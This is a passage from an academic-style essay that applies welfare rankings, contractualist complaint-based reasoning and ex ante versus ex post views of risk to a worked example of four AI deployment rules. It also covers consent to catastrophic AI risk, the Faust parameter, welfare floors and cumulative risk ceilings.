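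In another of Suppes's examples, one outcome gives two people the best and the worst of seven results, and another gives them the third and fourth best. Suppes thinks the more even outcome seems fairer, but the test doesn't rank either above the other. His rule of conduct, which is based on the test, tells people to choose an action that can never lead to an outcome that another beats. Here the rule leads both people to the best-and-worst result, so an option that no other option beats may still be a bad one.

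### Adding up from the bottom

Generalised Lorenz dominance ranks more pairs because it assumes some aversion to inequality. It compares running totals, starting with the lowest level, then adding the second lowest, and so on until everyone is included. One option beats another if its running total is never lower and is higher at least once.

| Deployment rule | Lowest | Lowest two | Lowest three | Lowest four | All five |
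|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 20 | 50 | 100 | 160 | 240 |
| Staged access | 27 | 58 | 108 | 170 | 270 |
| Release with levy | 34 | 70 | 114 | 180 | 275 |
| Open release | 28 | 58 | 98 | 168 | 300 |

The levy ranks above staged access, and staged access ranks above Hold. Open release stays unranked against all three because it has the highest total, but its three lowest groups have a smaller combined total than under any other rule.

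Anthony Shorrocks proved the theorem behind this test in 1983. An option passes if and only if it scores at least as high as the alternative on every welfare function that is impartial, rises with each person's welfare and is averse to inequality. A function is averse to inequality if its value rises when a point of welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing which of them is better off.

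Comparing staged access with the levy shows why the theorem works. The sorted levels under staged access are 27, 31, 50, 62 and 100. Moving six points from the group at 50 to the group at 27, and five from the group at 100 to the group at 31, changes the levels to 33, 36, 44, 62 and 95. Adding one point to the lowest group and four to the group at 62 then gives the levy's levels. Anyone averse to inequality approves of both transfers, and anyone who wants people to be better off approves of both additions, so someone who holds both views prefers the levy however strong their aversion to inequality is.

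When the running totals of two rules cross, some functions of this kind favour one rule and some favour the other. Open release and Hold cross narrowly, where open release has a total of 98 and Hold has 100. Suppose someone thinks that welfare matters up to a decent level of 50 and hardly at all beyond it. If each group's welfare is counted only up to 50, Hold scores 200 and open release scores 198. Atkinson's formula ranks open release above Hold at every value of g, so this pair is unranked only because the theorem also covers many other views.

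Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) recall that economists had treated the ordinary Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income held by the poorest part of the population, mainly as a description of inequality, so its link to agreement among welfare functions came as a surprise. Shorrocks let the total vary, which is essential here because the totals range from 240 to 300. A rule would look worse on a curve of shares alone if the owners gained and nobody lost.

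Comparing running totals requires comparable units as well as comparable levels, which is more than the Suppes-Sen test requires. It doesn't require a meaningful zero. Adding 20 to every number raises all four rules' totals by the same amount within each column of the table, so the ranking doesn't change. The same addition reversed the order of the levy and open release under the sum of logarithms.

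### Sen's case for leaving gaps

Sen argued in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a ranking can be useful even if it doesn't compare every pair of options. His example is the burning of Rome, which delighted Nero and made the other Romans suffer. We can say that total welfare fell without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with a citizen's pain, because no credible comparison would change the answer.

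The same reasoning applies to the plain sum in the example. Under open release, the winners gain 82 points compared with Hold and the losers lose 22, so open release has the higher total unless a loser's point is worth more than about 3.7 times a winner's. The levy's lead over staged access reverses at a ratio of only about 1.5, because the winners gain 16 points and the losers lose 11. Sen would accept the rankings that hold under every reasonable way of comparing people and leave the rest open.

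In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he added that we can compare the available options without first describing a perfectly just society. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help us decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. Likewise, a regulator can conclude that the levy is better than staged access without a theory of how an ideal world would share the benefits of AI.

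A small improvement may make a larger one harder to achieve. Staged access may beat Hold this year, but the organisations that get early access might then lobby to keep everyone else out. This is a good reason to include later effects in the welfare levels, but it doesn't show that anyone has to know the ideal before comparing the rules.

A more serious difficulty is that someone has to decide which criteria count as reasonable. If the view that welfare hardly matters above 50 counts as reasonable, Hold and open release are unranked; otherwise, open release may rank above Hold. The more views we admit, the fewer pairs we can rank. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) objects that an incomplete ranking can leave almost all options unranked when they involve populations of different sizes, well-being with several dimensions or fairness between generations. A long-lasting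 choice about AI could involve all three.

In the example, anyone who accepts generalised Lorenz dominance can drop Hold and staged access, because the levy beats both. That leaves the levy and open release, the pair that people who agree about the facts are most likely to argue over. The levy is ahead in the first four running totals, by 6, 12, 16 and 12 points, and behind by 25 in the last. If open release brought the owners to 107 or less, the levy would beat it too. The dispute is therefore about whether the owners' 25 points above 107 can justify what the groups below them give up.

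When some pairs of options can't be ranked, Sen says we may pick any option that no other option beats. He illustrates this with Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't decide between two haystacks, although either was better than starving. This advice works well when the options are much alike, but it is less helpful to a company whose choice puts workers at 44 or at 30.

### The people behind the places

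The excluded can object to ranking staged access above Hold, since they fall from 30 to 27. The sorted list doesn't show their loss, because 27 is still higher than the 20 the ill had under Hold. The list would be the same if the ill had risen to 27 and the excluded to 31, in which case nobody would have lost anything.

Fish (2019) argues in *Against Anonymous Pareto* that the reasons people find the ordinary Pareto principle so compelling are reasons to doubt a version that ignores who gets which outcome. An ordinary Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, so nobody has grounds to complain. If only the sorted list of outcomes has to improve, some people can end up worse off and may have grounds to complain.

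Defenders can reply that the objection gives special protection to whoever is better off under Hold. They can ask why the excluded should keep 3 points when people who have even less would miss out on 11 as a result. Neither dominance test uses a baseline, so neither can be accused of favouring whatever is already in place. But this impartiality needs an argument too. Francis notes in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases* that formal work on the value of populations often assumes it without much support, although it is a powerful principle and not obviously true.

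The two standards also require the owners to give up different amounts. Fully compensating everyone who loses from open release takes 22 points. Beating all the original rules on running totals takes only 16, with 6 going to the excluded and 10 to the workers. The sorted levels are then 34, 40, 40, 70 and 116. The workers are still 10 points below their level under Hold, so they are unlikely to be satisfied.

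### Choosing policies from data

Governments that apply these ideas usually have incomes for only a sample of people, so a narrow lead, such as 31 against 30, may be due to chance. Beach and Davidson (2025) provide statistical tests for comparisons by rank and for generalised Lorenz dominance, and illustrate them with Canadian census data.

An official deciding whom to train or treat also faces too many possible rules to compare in pairs, so statisticians choose a welfare function and search for the rule that maximises it. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, maximise the average outcome among the worst-off share α of the population. This is the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches maximin as α shrinks towards zero. When the groups are equal in size, the measure is the running total divided by the number of groups it covers. In the example, an α of 60%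 covers the three lowest groups, which average 33.3 under Hold and 32.7 under open release.

In 2021, Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proposed a less abrupt measure, which Fan and colleagues use for comparison. It gives everyone some weight, but more to people who rank lower. In the standard version, based on the Gini measure of inequality, the weights for five equal groups are in the ratio 9:7:5:3:1 from the bottom up. With these weights, the levy averages 42.8, open release 40.2, staged access 39.8 and Hold 36.0. Any weights that fall as rank rises would put the levy ahead of staged access and Hold, because such weights respect generalised Lorenz dominance. The levy's lead over open release depends on the weights chosen.

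Fan and colleagues tested their method on an American job-training experiment with 9,223 applicants, using earnings 30 months later as the outcome. Offering training to everybody did better than offering it to nobody at all six values of α they examined. Average earnings were $451 with training offered and $377 without it for the worst-off quarter, and $16,520 and $15,241 for the whole group. This is close to a dominance result, although the margins of error overlap at the lower values of α.

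Rules that select people by education and past earnings were harder to rank. Compared with the rule that maximised average earnings, the best such rule for the bottom quarter raised that quarter's average from $453 to $531 but lowered the overall average from $16,673 to $15,773. Fan and colleagues emphasise that maximising the overall average leaves the bottom quarter's average 14.6% lower than it could be, while choosing the best rule for that quarter lowers the overall average by only 5.4%. They advise policymakers who want more equality to focus on the bottom 25% or 30%.

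The trade looks worse in dollars. Average earnings rise by $78 in the bottom quarter and fall by about $1,230 across the other three quarters, so the people higher up lose roughly $47 for every dollar gained at the bottom. The bottom quarter may not contain the same people under both rules. Someone could still defend the trade, since a dollar matters a great deal to a person with almost no earnings, but they would need to justify putting a very large weight on gains at the bottom.

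Fan and colleagues mention that better-off people could be protected by considering only rules that do at least as well as no treatment at every rank. This makes passing the Suppes-Sen test a condition for considering a rule. If Hold is the baseline, only staged access would qualify, so the company would have to choose it even though the levy has a higher average for the worst off at every value of α.

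Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, begin with the Pareto frontier for two groups, such as women and men. They then select the rule on the frontier that is least unfair by a chosen measure, for example the difference between the groups' chances of getting a place. The order matters because a rule selected for fairness first might give nobody a place, which would leave the groups equal.

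Their application concerns an entrepreneurship programme with 335 applicants, 26% of them women, and at most 150 places. Success meant working in the start-up after the programme ended. In one version of the analysis, the rule that maximised total success had estimated success rates of 37.6% for women and 27.2% for men. When the rule had to ignore gender and help women at least as much as men, both rates fell, to 33.1% and 26.5%. This is good evidence for starting with the frontier, at least where no law requires these restrictions.

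Viviano and Bradic also count it as an advantage that nobody has to publicly justify a weight for each group. Yet their measures of unfairness imply such weights. Minimising the absolute difference in selection chances gave women's welfare a weight of 92%, and raised their success rate to 43.3% while lowering men's to 20.8%. A measure based on whether one group would envy the other's treatment gave women a weight of 38% and left both success rates the same as when maximising total success.

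The choice of measure would matter even more for the four deployment rules, because all of them are on the Pareto frontier and the first step removes none. If unfairness is the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, Hold ranks first, with a gap of 60 points against 61 under the levy. If it is the ratio between them, the levy ranks first, with a ratio of about 2.8 to 1 against 4 to 1 under Hold.

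## Judging a rule by its strongest individual complaint

Adding up welfare can justify almost any loss to one person if enough other people each gain a little. Giving priority to the worse off raises the number of people needed but doesn't remove the problem. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrates it with a case that Steuwer (2021) retells in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by cutting the signal for about fifteen minutes during a World Cup match, which would upset millions of viewers. With enough viewers, their total annoyance exceeds his pain. Most people would free him however many are watching.

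They can defend this by comparing people one at a time, since no single viewer would lose nearly as much as Jones. A complaint here is one person's objection to a rule because of what that person would lose under it. If complaints can't be added together, the best rule is the one whose strongest complaint is weakest.

### Scanlon's contractualism

Scanlon developed this idea into a theory called contractualism, chiefly in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People don't have to actually agree to the principles, because the test is whether anyone would have good reason to reject them. Unlike the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the people in Scanlon's theory know who they are, and they take account of others because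 they want to be able to justify themselves to those others.

Whether someone can reasonably reject a rule depends on the alternatives. A worker who loses 6 points under the levy has an objection to it, but she can't reasonably reject it if every other rule would make someone lose more. Her objection can only be about her own loss, so she can't add that ten thousand colleagues will lose 6 points too.

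In Scanlon's theory, people can object to more than a loss of welfare. A principle that assigns burdens by race may burden someone no more heavily than one that assigns them at random, but it also fails to respect that person. People excluded under staged access could object on similar grounds, since they lose their 3 points because of where they live. Their objection is weaker if the company can only vet customers in the countries it chose than if it chose those countries because customers there pay more. The numbers below do not account for such reasons.

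### Should numbers count?

In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek described a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers both. Five swimmers are on one rock and one is on the other. Each will drown if the lifeguard goes to the other rock, so each has an equally strong complaint, and the five can't combine theirs. A coin toss would give all six an even chance. Some contractualists accept that the lifeguard should toss one, but most people think she should save the five.

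Contractualists who agree with most people that the lifeguard should save the larger group usually use numbers to break ties. With one swimmer on each rock, the two claims would balance. If four more people join one of the swimmers and the lifeguard still tosses a coin, she acts as though those four weren't there, and any of them can object to that on their own behalf. This argument lets numbers matter without adding one person's loss to another's, though Michael Otsuka has criticised it.

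A tie-break doesn't help when complaints are only nearly equal. Suppose open release would leave one worker 20 points worse off and each of a million patients 19 points better off. A strict comparison of complaints would rule out release, because the worker's complaint is larger. Parfit's version compares one person's hundred years of agony with a hundred years minus a day for each of a million people. A contractualist could treat such close complaints as equal and favor the larger group. Utilitarians answer that another day of agony is no less bad for someone who has already suffered for almost a century. It's also hard to say how close two complaints must be to count as equal, and whether 15 is close enough to 20 if 19 is.

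Parfit also argued that comparing individuals' complaints can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In one of his cases, Blue faces 100 days of pain, many other people face 10 days each, and we can treat either Blue or the others. Most people would treat Blue. In another case, everyone faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all of hers or spare everybody, including Blue, 10 days. Blue still has the most at stake, so a strict comparison favours treating her alone, a conclusion Parfit calls clearly false. He thinks Blue comes first in the original case because she would otherwise be much worse off than the others. That is a reason to give priority to people who are worse off, but it doesn't rule out adding together benefits to different people.

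Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, is harsher. She argues that many of contractualists' alternatives to aggregation are aggregation under a different name. The others, she says, work only in rare cases and would forbid all action if applied to ordinary conduct that puts people at risk.

### Complaints compared with what?

Nobody can measure a complaint without a reference point. One candidate is Hold, so that a complaint is a loss. Another is the most a person could get under any rule on the list. The gap between that and what the person actually gets is their regret. (Decision theorists use the same word in a rule for unknown probabilities, where the comparison runs across possible states of the world.)

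| Deployment rule | Largest loss against Hold | Largest regret | Largest regret if open release is off the list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 0 | 52 (owners) | 20 (owners) |
| Staged access | 3 (excluded) | 32 (owners) | 9 (excluded) |
| Release with levy | 6 (workers) | 37 (owners) | 6 (workers) |
| Open release | 20 (workers) | 20 (workers) | – |

Open release is the worst of the four rules on losses and the best on regret. The workers' complaint against it is 20 on both measures. The ranking changes because open release gives the owners a chance of reaching 132, so on regret they have a very large complaint against each of the other three rules.

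If complaints are measured by losses, Hold always ranks first, because nobody can lose against the baseline by staying there. This measure therefore shares the status quo bias of the benefit-to-all standard, although it does rank the other rules by the largest loss each imposes on anyone. Measuring complaints by regret avoids that bias but counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss. An owner who ends at 95 when 132 was possible has nearly twice the complaint of a worker who falls from 50 to 30.

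The last column is more troubling. If a government bans open release and it drops off the list, the levy's largest regret falls from 37 to 6, and the largest regret for staged access falls from 32 to 9. The levy then ranks ahead of staged access, although nobody's welfare under either rule has changed. A company that wanted staged access could exploit this by keeping open release on the list with no intention of choosing it.

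Defenders can reply that alternatives do affect complaints. A patient has more reason to object to a poor drug if a better one is available. That seems right, but then someone must decide which options are really available, and with an unreleased AI system the company usually decides.

When we compare two rules at a time, the other options don't affect the result. If we choose the levy over open release, the owners lose 37. If we choose open release over the levy, the workers lose 14. The larger complaint is against the levy, so open release wins. Comparing all six pairs this way ranks open release first, then the levy, staged access and Hold, which happens to match the ranking by plain sum.

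Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three people get 10, 11 and 12 points under rule A, 12, 10 and 11 under rule B, and 11, 12 and 10 under rule C. If we move from A to B, one person gains 2 points and the other two lose 1 each, so B beats A. For the same reason, C beats B and A beats C.

### Should losses to the badly off weigh more?

The owners' large regrets suggest that the test is missing something. Parfit proposes that the worse off people are, the stronger their grounds for rejecting a principle. We can add this to the test by applying Atkinson's formula to each person's actual level and best possible level, then taking the difference.

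| Deployment rule | Largest regret, no priority (g = 0) | g = 1 | g = 2 (times 1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 52 | 0.69 | 25.0 |
| Staged access | 32 | 0.29 | 9.3 |
| Release with levy | 37 | 0.33 | 4.4 |
| Open release | 20 | 0.51 | 13.3 |

The figures are comparable only within a column. Open release does best without priority, staged access does best at g = 1, and the levy does best at g = 2. Hold comes last in every column, and once there is priority, the ill have the strongest complaint against it, because they get 20 points and could have had 40. Priority also matters when we measure complaints as losses relative to Hold. The workers lose more under the levy (6 points) than the excluded lose under staged access (3 points), but the excluded have the stronger complaint once g exceeds about 1.4.

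A worker might object that her complaint is about what the company did to her, and that it is no weaker because somebody else is poorer, just as a thief who robs a rich man still wrongs him. This objection is good when someone loses what they already had, but much less convincing when owners complain that a windfall could have been bigger. It therefore seems reasonable to give some extra weight to the complaints of the badly off, at least when they are about missed gains, but anyone who does so faces the same difficulty over g as a prioritarian who adds up welfare.

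### Complaints about risk

Most harm from a release is a matter of chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Bob, who benefits all his life from living among drivers until one of them, through no fault of her own, kills him. In hindsight, he would have been better off if driving had been banned, and no one else would have lost as much from a ban as he lost without one. If we judge complaints by outcomes (ex post), we would have to forbid driving and almost every other useful activity, because in a large population each eventually kills someone. If we judge them by prospects (ex ante), Bob had little to complain about, because he faced a tiny risk in return for large benefits.

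Scanlon first favoured the ex post view but later changed his mind, partly because of Johann Frick. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with a case that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
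- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail the other 1,000, whose names we know.

If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 on average to each child and Vaccine 1 is worth 8, so anyone choosing for a single child would pick Vaccine 2. Since this is true of every child, Frick thinks we can justify Vaccine 2 to all of them, including the thousand or so who will die. Vaccine 3 comes last because the named children have no chance of survival. On the ex post view, we should choose Vaccine 1, since somebody is virtually certain to die under either of the others.

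Even here, the strength of a complaint depends on the alternative. Rüger notes that if the alternative to Vaccine 3 is Vaccine 1, the named children miss out on life with a paralysed leg rather than full health. Their complaint is therefore weaker than it first appears, though still much stronger than any other child's.

Rüger's main objection to Frick concerns 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will save the occupants but leave them slightly disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should spare her. If the boxes are opaque and anyone could be in any of them, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others.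 The ex ante view then implies that we should let him kill one person to spare 25 people a fairly minor injury. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should matter, and the trade is uncomfortably similar to leaving Jones to suffer so that others can watch football.

Steuwer proposes an intermediate view, on which how strong a complaint is depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled. Suppose officials must release a hazard either over Florida, where one man will lose a leg, or over California, where it will kill exactly one of 40 million people. If the victim will be whoever has a particular genetic predisposition, that person is certain to die and has a full complaint, even though nobody can name them. If a truly random process will pick the victim, each Californian faces only a one-in-40-million chance of death and has almost no complaint. A translator may resemble the person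 with the predisposition if her employer has already decided to replace her as soon as a system becomes available, even though the company selling it knows only that some translators will lose their jobs.

The interests of an identified person can also conflict with those of many people who each face a small risk. In another of Frick's cases, a mining company can rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 others. The safety work would save two lives on average, but the trapped miner has the strongest ex ante complaint, so Frick would rescue him. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save about 20 lives, and Frick concedes that his theory goes too far in still favoring the rescue. He would then also consider people's well-being in general. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could patch their theory in the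 same way, and that a theory open to such patches isn't worth much on its own.

A deployment rule can create the same conflict. A patient who needs a drug that the system could help design is like the trapped miner. The people whom someone might later harm with the system are like the miners still at work, and there may be far more than a thousand of them.

People who bear a risk and get nothing for it are also a problem for the ex ante view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants none of the benefits of modern life and dies when debris falls from a passing plane. He could have objected to the flights in advance. One answer is that he benefits from a broader freedom to live as one chooses, which also allows other people to fly. The same answer could apply to people who avoid AI, though it becomes less convincing as the risk grows.

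*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't show that victims of risky social practices ought to receive reasonable compensation for the harm they eventually suffer. For example, if the risk was in Bob's interest when he bore it, he has no ex ante complaint that compensation could address.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope (2012)* presents the choice between these views as a dilemma. Ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, while a fully ex ante view is hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis. For a release with scattered, modest risks, the ex ante view looks more reasonable, because ex post objections could also rule out driving, and hardly anyone wants to live in a society that forbids it. The ex ante view is least plausible when the interests of a few identified people conflict with those of a very large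 number of statistical people.

### Consent to catastrophic risk

Neither the ex ante nor the ex post view adequately accounts for a risk of killing everyone. Suppose two releases each give every person a one-in-a-million chance of death. The first would kill people independently of each other, so about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would die. The second would kill everyone or no one. Each person's prospects are the same, so the ex ante complaints are equal. Ex post, the first release is worse, because somebody is almost certain to die, while the second has only a one-in-a-million chance of harming anyone. But extinction would also destroy everything people hoped to leave behind, and the people who would never be born can't complain about it.

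Critics of AI companies often raise a different objection, that nobody asked the people at risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family whose taxi reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and the family would refuse.

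Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He admits that a new model may do far more good than saving five minutes, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. But the stakes are eight billion lives instead of four, and the driver at least asked. GPT-5 has since been released without causing human extinction, but that doesn't settle whether releasing it was acceptable, just as a safe landing wouldn't show that the driver was right to jump.

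Some risk has to be acceptable, since even crossing a street carries a minute chance of causing a global disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't state his own limit, but he judges the current risk to be in double digits and well above it. He also warns against applying the limit to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving all of them would fall below one half after 35 releases.

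Consent is harder to obtain from eight billion people than from four. In medicine, patients can refuse treatment. If each person on Earth could veto a technology, large projects would stop, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that anything less than a right to opt out shouldn't count as informed consent. Häggström accepts that the medical model doesn't transfer and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. An American election would still exclude people in other countries, such as the girl in Azerbaijan.

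Others argue that developing superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity is an impermissible imposition. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, traces this argument to Anthony Aguirre and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. More than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action against uncontrolled development. The signatures show that many people object, but they don't give the rest of the world a way to agree or refuse.

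Two ideas from political philosophy that Rost applies to AI systems in government also apply to the companies that build them. David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them, so a company could be right about the risk and still lack the authority to take it. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* similarly accuses AI companies of talking about democracy while deploying very dangerous technology without the people's consent. A regulator able to stop a release would partly answer Pettit's objection, even if the risk stayed the same.

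### Delay without consent

Sick people never agreed to Hold either. If a company keeps back a system that would have brought them treatments, some of them may die waiting. How many depends on how much sooner the treatments would have come, which models of deployment timing are meant to estimate. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk for a related reason, which is that humanity faces many other dangers even without advanced AI, and AI might save us from them. A principle that always forbids exposing people to death without their consent would rule out both release and delay, so it can't help us choose between them.

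One answer is that imposing a danger is worse than failing to remove one. A driver who refuses to jump the gap may make a passenger late for hospital, but he doesn't wrong her as he would by killing her in the attempt. This distinction helps justify a company's decision to keep its own system in-house. It does less to justify a government ban, which stops a willing seller from supplying a willing patient and so is closer to blocking the road to the hospital. Defenders of delay can add that a government can lift a ban later, while extinction is permanent. But the death of a patient during the ban is also permanent, and the system may have been her only chance of survival.

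Looking only at individual complaints can give an alarming result here. Suppose a year's delay would remove a 2% risk of killing everyone, and one patient has a 10% chance of dying in that year from a disease that the system would cure at once. Delay makes her death 8 percentage points more likely, while release makes a healthy person's death about 2 points more likely. Her complaint is the strongest, so on the ex ante view the company should release the system, despite an average loss of about 160 million lives. Frick could avoid this by appealing to well-being in general, as he does for the miners, but the choice would then depend on how many people are affected.

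### Floors and rights as limits

Complaints can also set limits that every rule must respect. We can then use another criterion to choose among the rules that remain. The simplest such limit is a welfare floor. If no group may fall below 30, only the levy qualifies, because its worst-off group has 34, while Hold, staged access and open release each leave some group below 30. Since a floor can rule out Hold, it can require the company to act. Scanlon's Rescue Principle supports floors of this kind. It holds that we act wrongly if we fail to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when we could prevent it with a slight or moderate sacrifice.

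Anyone who sets a floor needs a fallback in case no rule meets it. In the example, no rule meets a floor of 35. A floor can also conflict with a limit on losses. If nobody may fall below 30, only the levy passes, but it makes somebody lose more than 5 points against Hold, so adding a 5-point limit on losses leaves no rule at all. Thomas Nagel feared that the real world is like this, and that every possible principle of aid would either demand too much of the affluent or do too little for the destitute, so that somebody could reasonably reject it.

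Rights limit what anyone may do to people, however well or badly off they are. Scanlon allows that people could reasonably reject a principle permitting us to kill someone to save others, even if the total benefit is very great. People may also have a right to know about danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes city officials who must remove hazardous waste. If they warn the public, some people will ignore the warnings, come to look and damage their lungs. If they remove the waste in secret, fewer people will get hurt, but none of the injured will have had a chance to stay away. Contractualists think the officials must warn the public, because people have reason to want control over the risks they face. The same reasoning would require a company to publish what it knows about a model's dangers, even if doing so attracted some misuse.

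A ceiling on catastrophic risk would protect people who had no say in the risk. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, which would probably trigger mandatory safety measures. Häggström's warning about repeated releases suggests that a ceiling should cover all of them together. For example, to keep the total risk from 20 independent releases below 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.1%. A single developer can't guarantee that the total stays below the ceiling, because its rivals' releases count toward it too.

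## Risk, and disagreement about risk

The worked example treats every outcome as certain. Suppose instead that open release has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that leaves all five groups at zero, and that the other three rules carry no such risk. The expected total under open release is then 300 × (1 − p). This is lower than the levy's 275 if p is above 8.3%, lower than staged access's 270 if p is above 10%, and lower than Hold's 240 if p is above 20%.

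Someone who maximises the plain sum would therefore choose open release over the levy even at a 5% risk of killing everyone, which most people would find shocking. The sum favours open release partly because it counts only the five groups. If we also counted the loss of humanity's future, and put the total loss from extinction at 30,000 points instead of 300, the levy would overtake open release at a risk of about 0.08%.

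If each group cares only about its own expected welfare, the users prefer open release to the levy until the risk reaches 5.7%, the ill until 15% and the owners until 28%. The workers and the excluded prefer the levy at any risk. So the owners, who control the decision, would accept more than three times the risk that the plain sum allows.

### Prospects and outcomes

We judge a risky rule ex ante by working out each person's prospects and then combining them across people. We judge it ex post by scoring each possible outcome for the whole population and then averaging the scores, weighted by probability. The plain sum gives the same answer in either order, but formulas that favour the worse off don't. The next table shows the highest risk at which open release still beats two of its rivals, first with the plain sum and then with square roots (g = 0.5).

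| Method | Beats the levy up to | Beats Hold up to |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain sum | 8.3% | 20% |
| Square roots, ex ante | 3.3% | 16.8% |
| Square roots, ex post | 1.7% | 8.8% |

With logarithms, open release beats Hold ex ante as long as the risk of catastrophe is no more than 14%. But ex post, any chance of catastrophe rules out open release, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The same difference lies behind Peter Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, that tossing a coin for the only place in a drug trial is better than simply giving it to one of two equally suitable patients. An ex ante view can agree with Diamond, but it has trouble with a comparison in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (Whitmeyer 2026) between tossing a coin to give one group everything and giving each group half for certain. The groups' prospects are equal in both cases, yet a planner may care that the coin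 toss leaves one group with nothing. Judged ex post, the split is better than the coin toss, but the coin toss is no better than choosing a winner outright. Most people would probably put the split first, the coin toss second and choosing a winner outright last, but neither view gives that ranking on its own.

The ex ante view also has an odd implication once the coin has landed. If a toss is better than a certain winner, the loser can ask for another toss, and so can the next loser. The natural reply is that she has had her fair chance, but then the value of an option depends on past events as well as on everyone's future prospects.

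Societies accept some lotteries and refuse others. Manski lists random tax audits, calls for jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery as American policies that treated people equally ex ante but unequally ex post. But the US government doesn't use a lottery to set federal income tax rates, and two Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same amount.

Ex ante fairness can also be easier to achieve when people have reasons to lie. In *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), Barak and Talgam-Cohen study where to put a facility that everyone wants nearby. Suppose two people live 2 kilometres apart. If the facility is built at the midpoint, each person travels 1 kilometre. If it is built at one of their homes, chosen by a coin toss, each person's expected journey is also 1 kilometre, but one of them always has to travel 2.

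The midpoint looks better, but one of them can move it to her own door by claiming to live 2 kilometres further out. With the coin toss, nobody can shorten their expected journey by lying. For people living along a line, Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that tossing a coin between the two outermost locations makes the largest expected journey as short as possible. If the aim is instead to minimise the longest journey anyone actually makes, no procedure that gives people reason to be truthful can guarantee an average below 1.5 times the optimum. A regulator who asks countries how much a release would hurt them faces a similar problem.

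The economist Marc Fleurbaey has made the best-known case for judging final outcomes. Suppose a release is certain to ruin one person in a thousand, but nobody knows whom. Everyone may favour it because their own chances look good. Yet we already know everything about the final distribution except who the victims will be, and an impartial judge shouldn't care who they are. If that distribution would look unacceptable once we knew who the victims were, we shouldn't accept it today just because they don't yet know.

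Fleurbaey's criterion converts each possible outcome into the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels by probability. With logarithms, open release is worth 49.9 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't, and Hold is worth 42.8, so open release beats Hold up to a risk of 14%. The ex ante calculation gives the same threshold, because a catastrophe that hits everyone equally adds risk without adding inequality.

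This criterion also allows the lone patient to accept a gamble with equal chances of 90 and 20 instead of staying at 50, which averaging the logarithms would forbid. But if we add a second person who stays at 50 whatever she does, the gamble is worth only 49.4, less than the 50 from declining it, and the criterion rejects it because either outcome now creates inequality. She could reasonably object that a stranger's existence should not stop her from taking a risk that affects nobody else.

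### Equality when everyone dies

Catastrophe poses a problem for anyone who values equality, because a disaster that kills everyone leaves no inequality. Under open release, the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups is 104 if things go well and zero if they go badly. If p is the risk of catastrophe, the expected gap is 104 × (1 − p), which drops below Hold's gap of 60 once p passes about 42%. Above that level, an analyst who looked only at expected gaps would prefer open release to Hold because catastrophe is so likely.

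No egalitarian ranks rules by gaps alone, and under any sensible weighting of equality and welfare, the lost welfare would outweigh the gain in equality. A subtler version of the problem remains when the expected number of deaths is the same. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that spreading risk fairly conflicts with avoiding catastrophes. An example with two people and three hazards, each with one expected death, illustrates the conflict.

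| Hazard | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One known person is certain to die | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each has an independent 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
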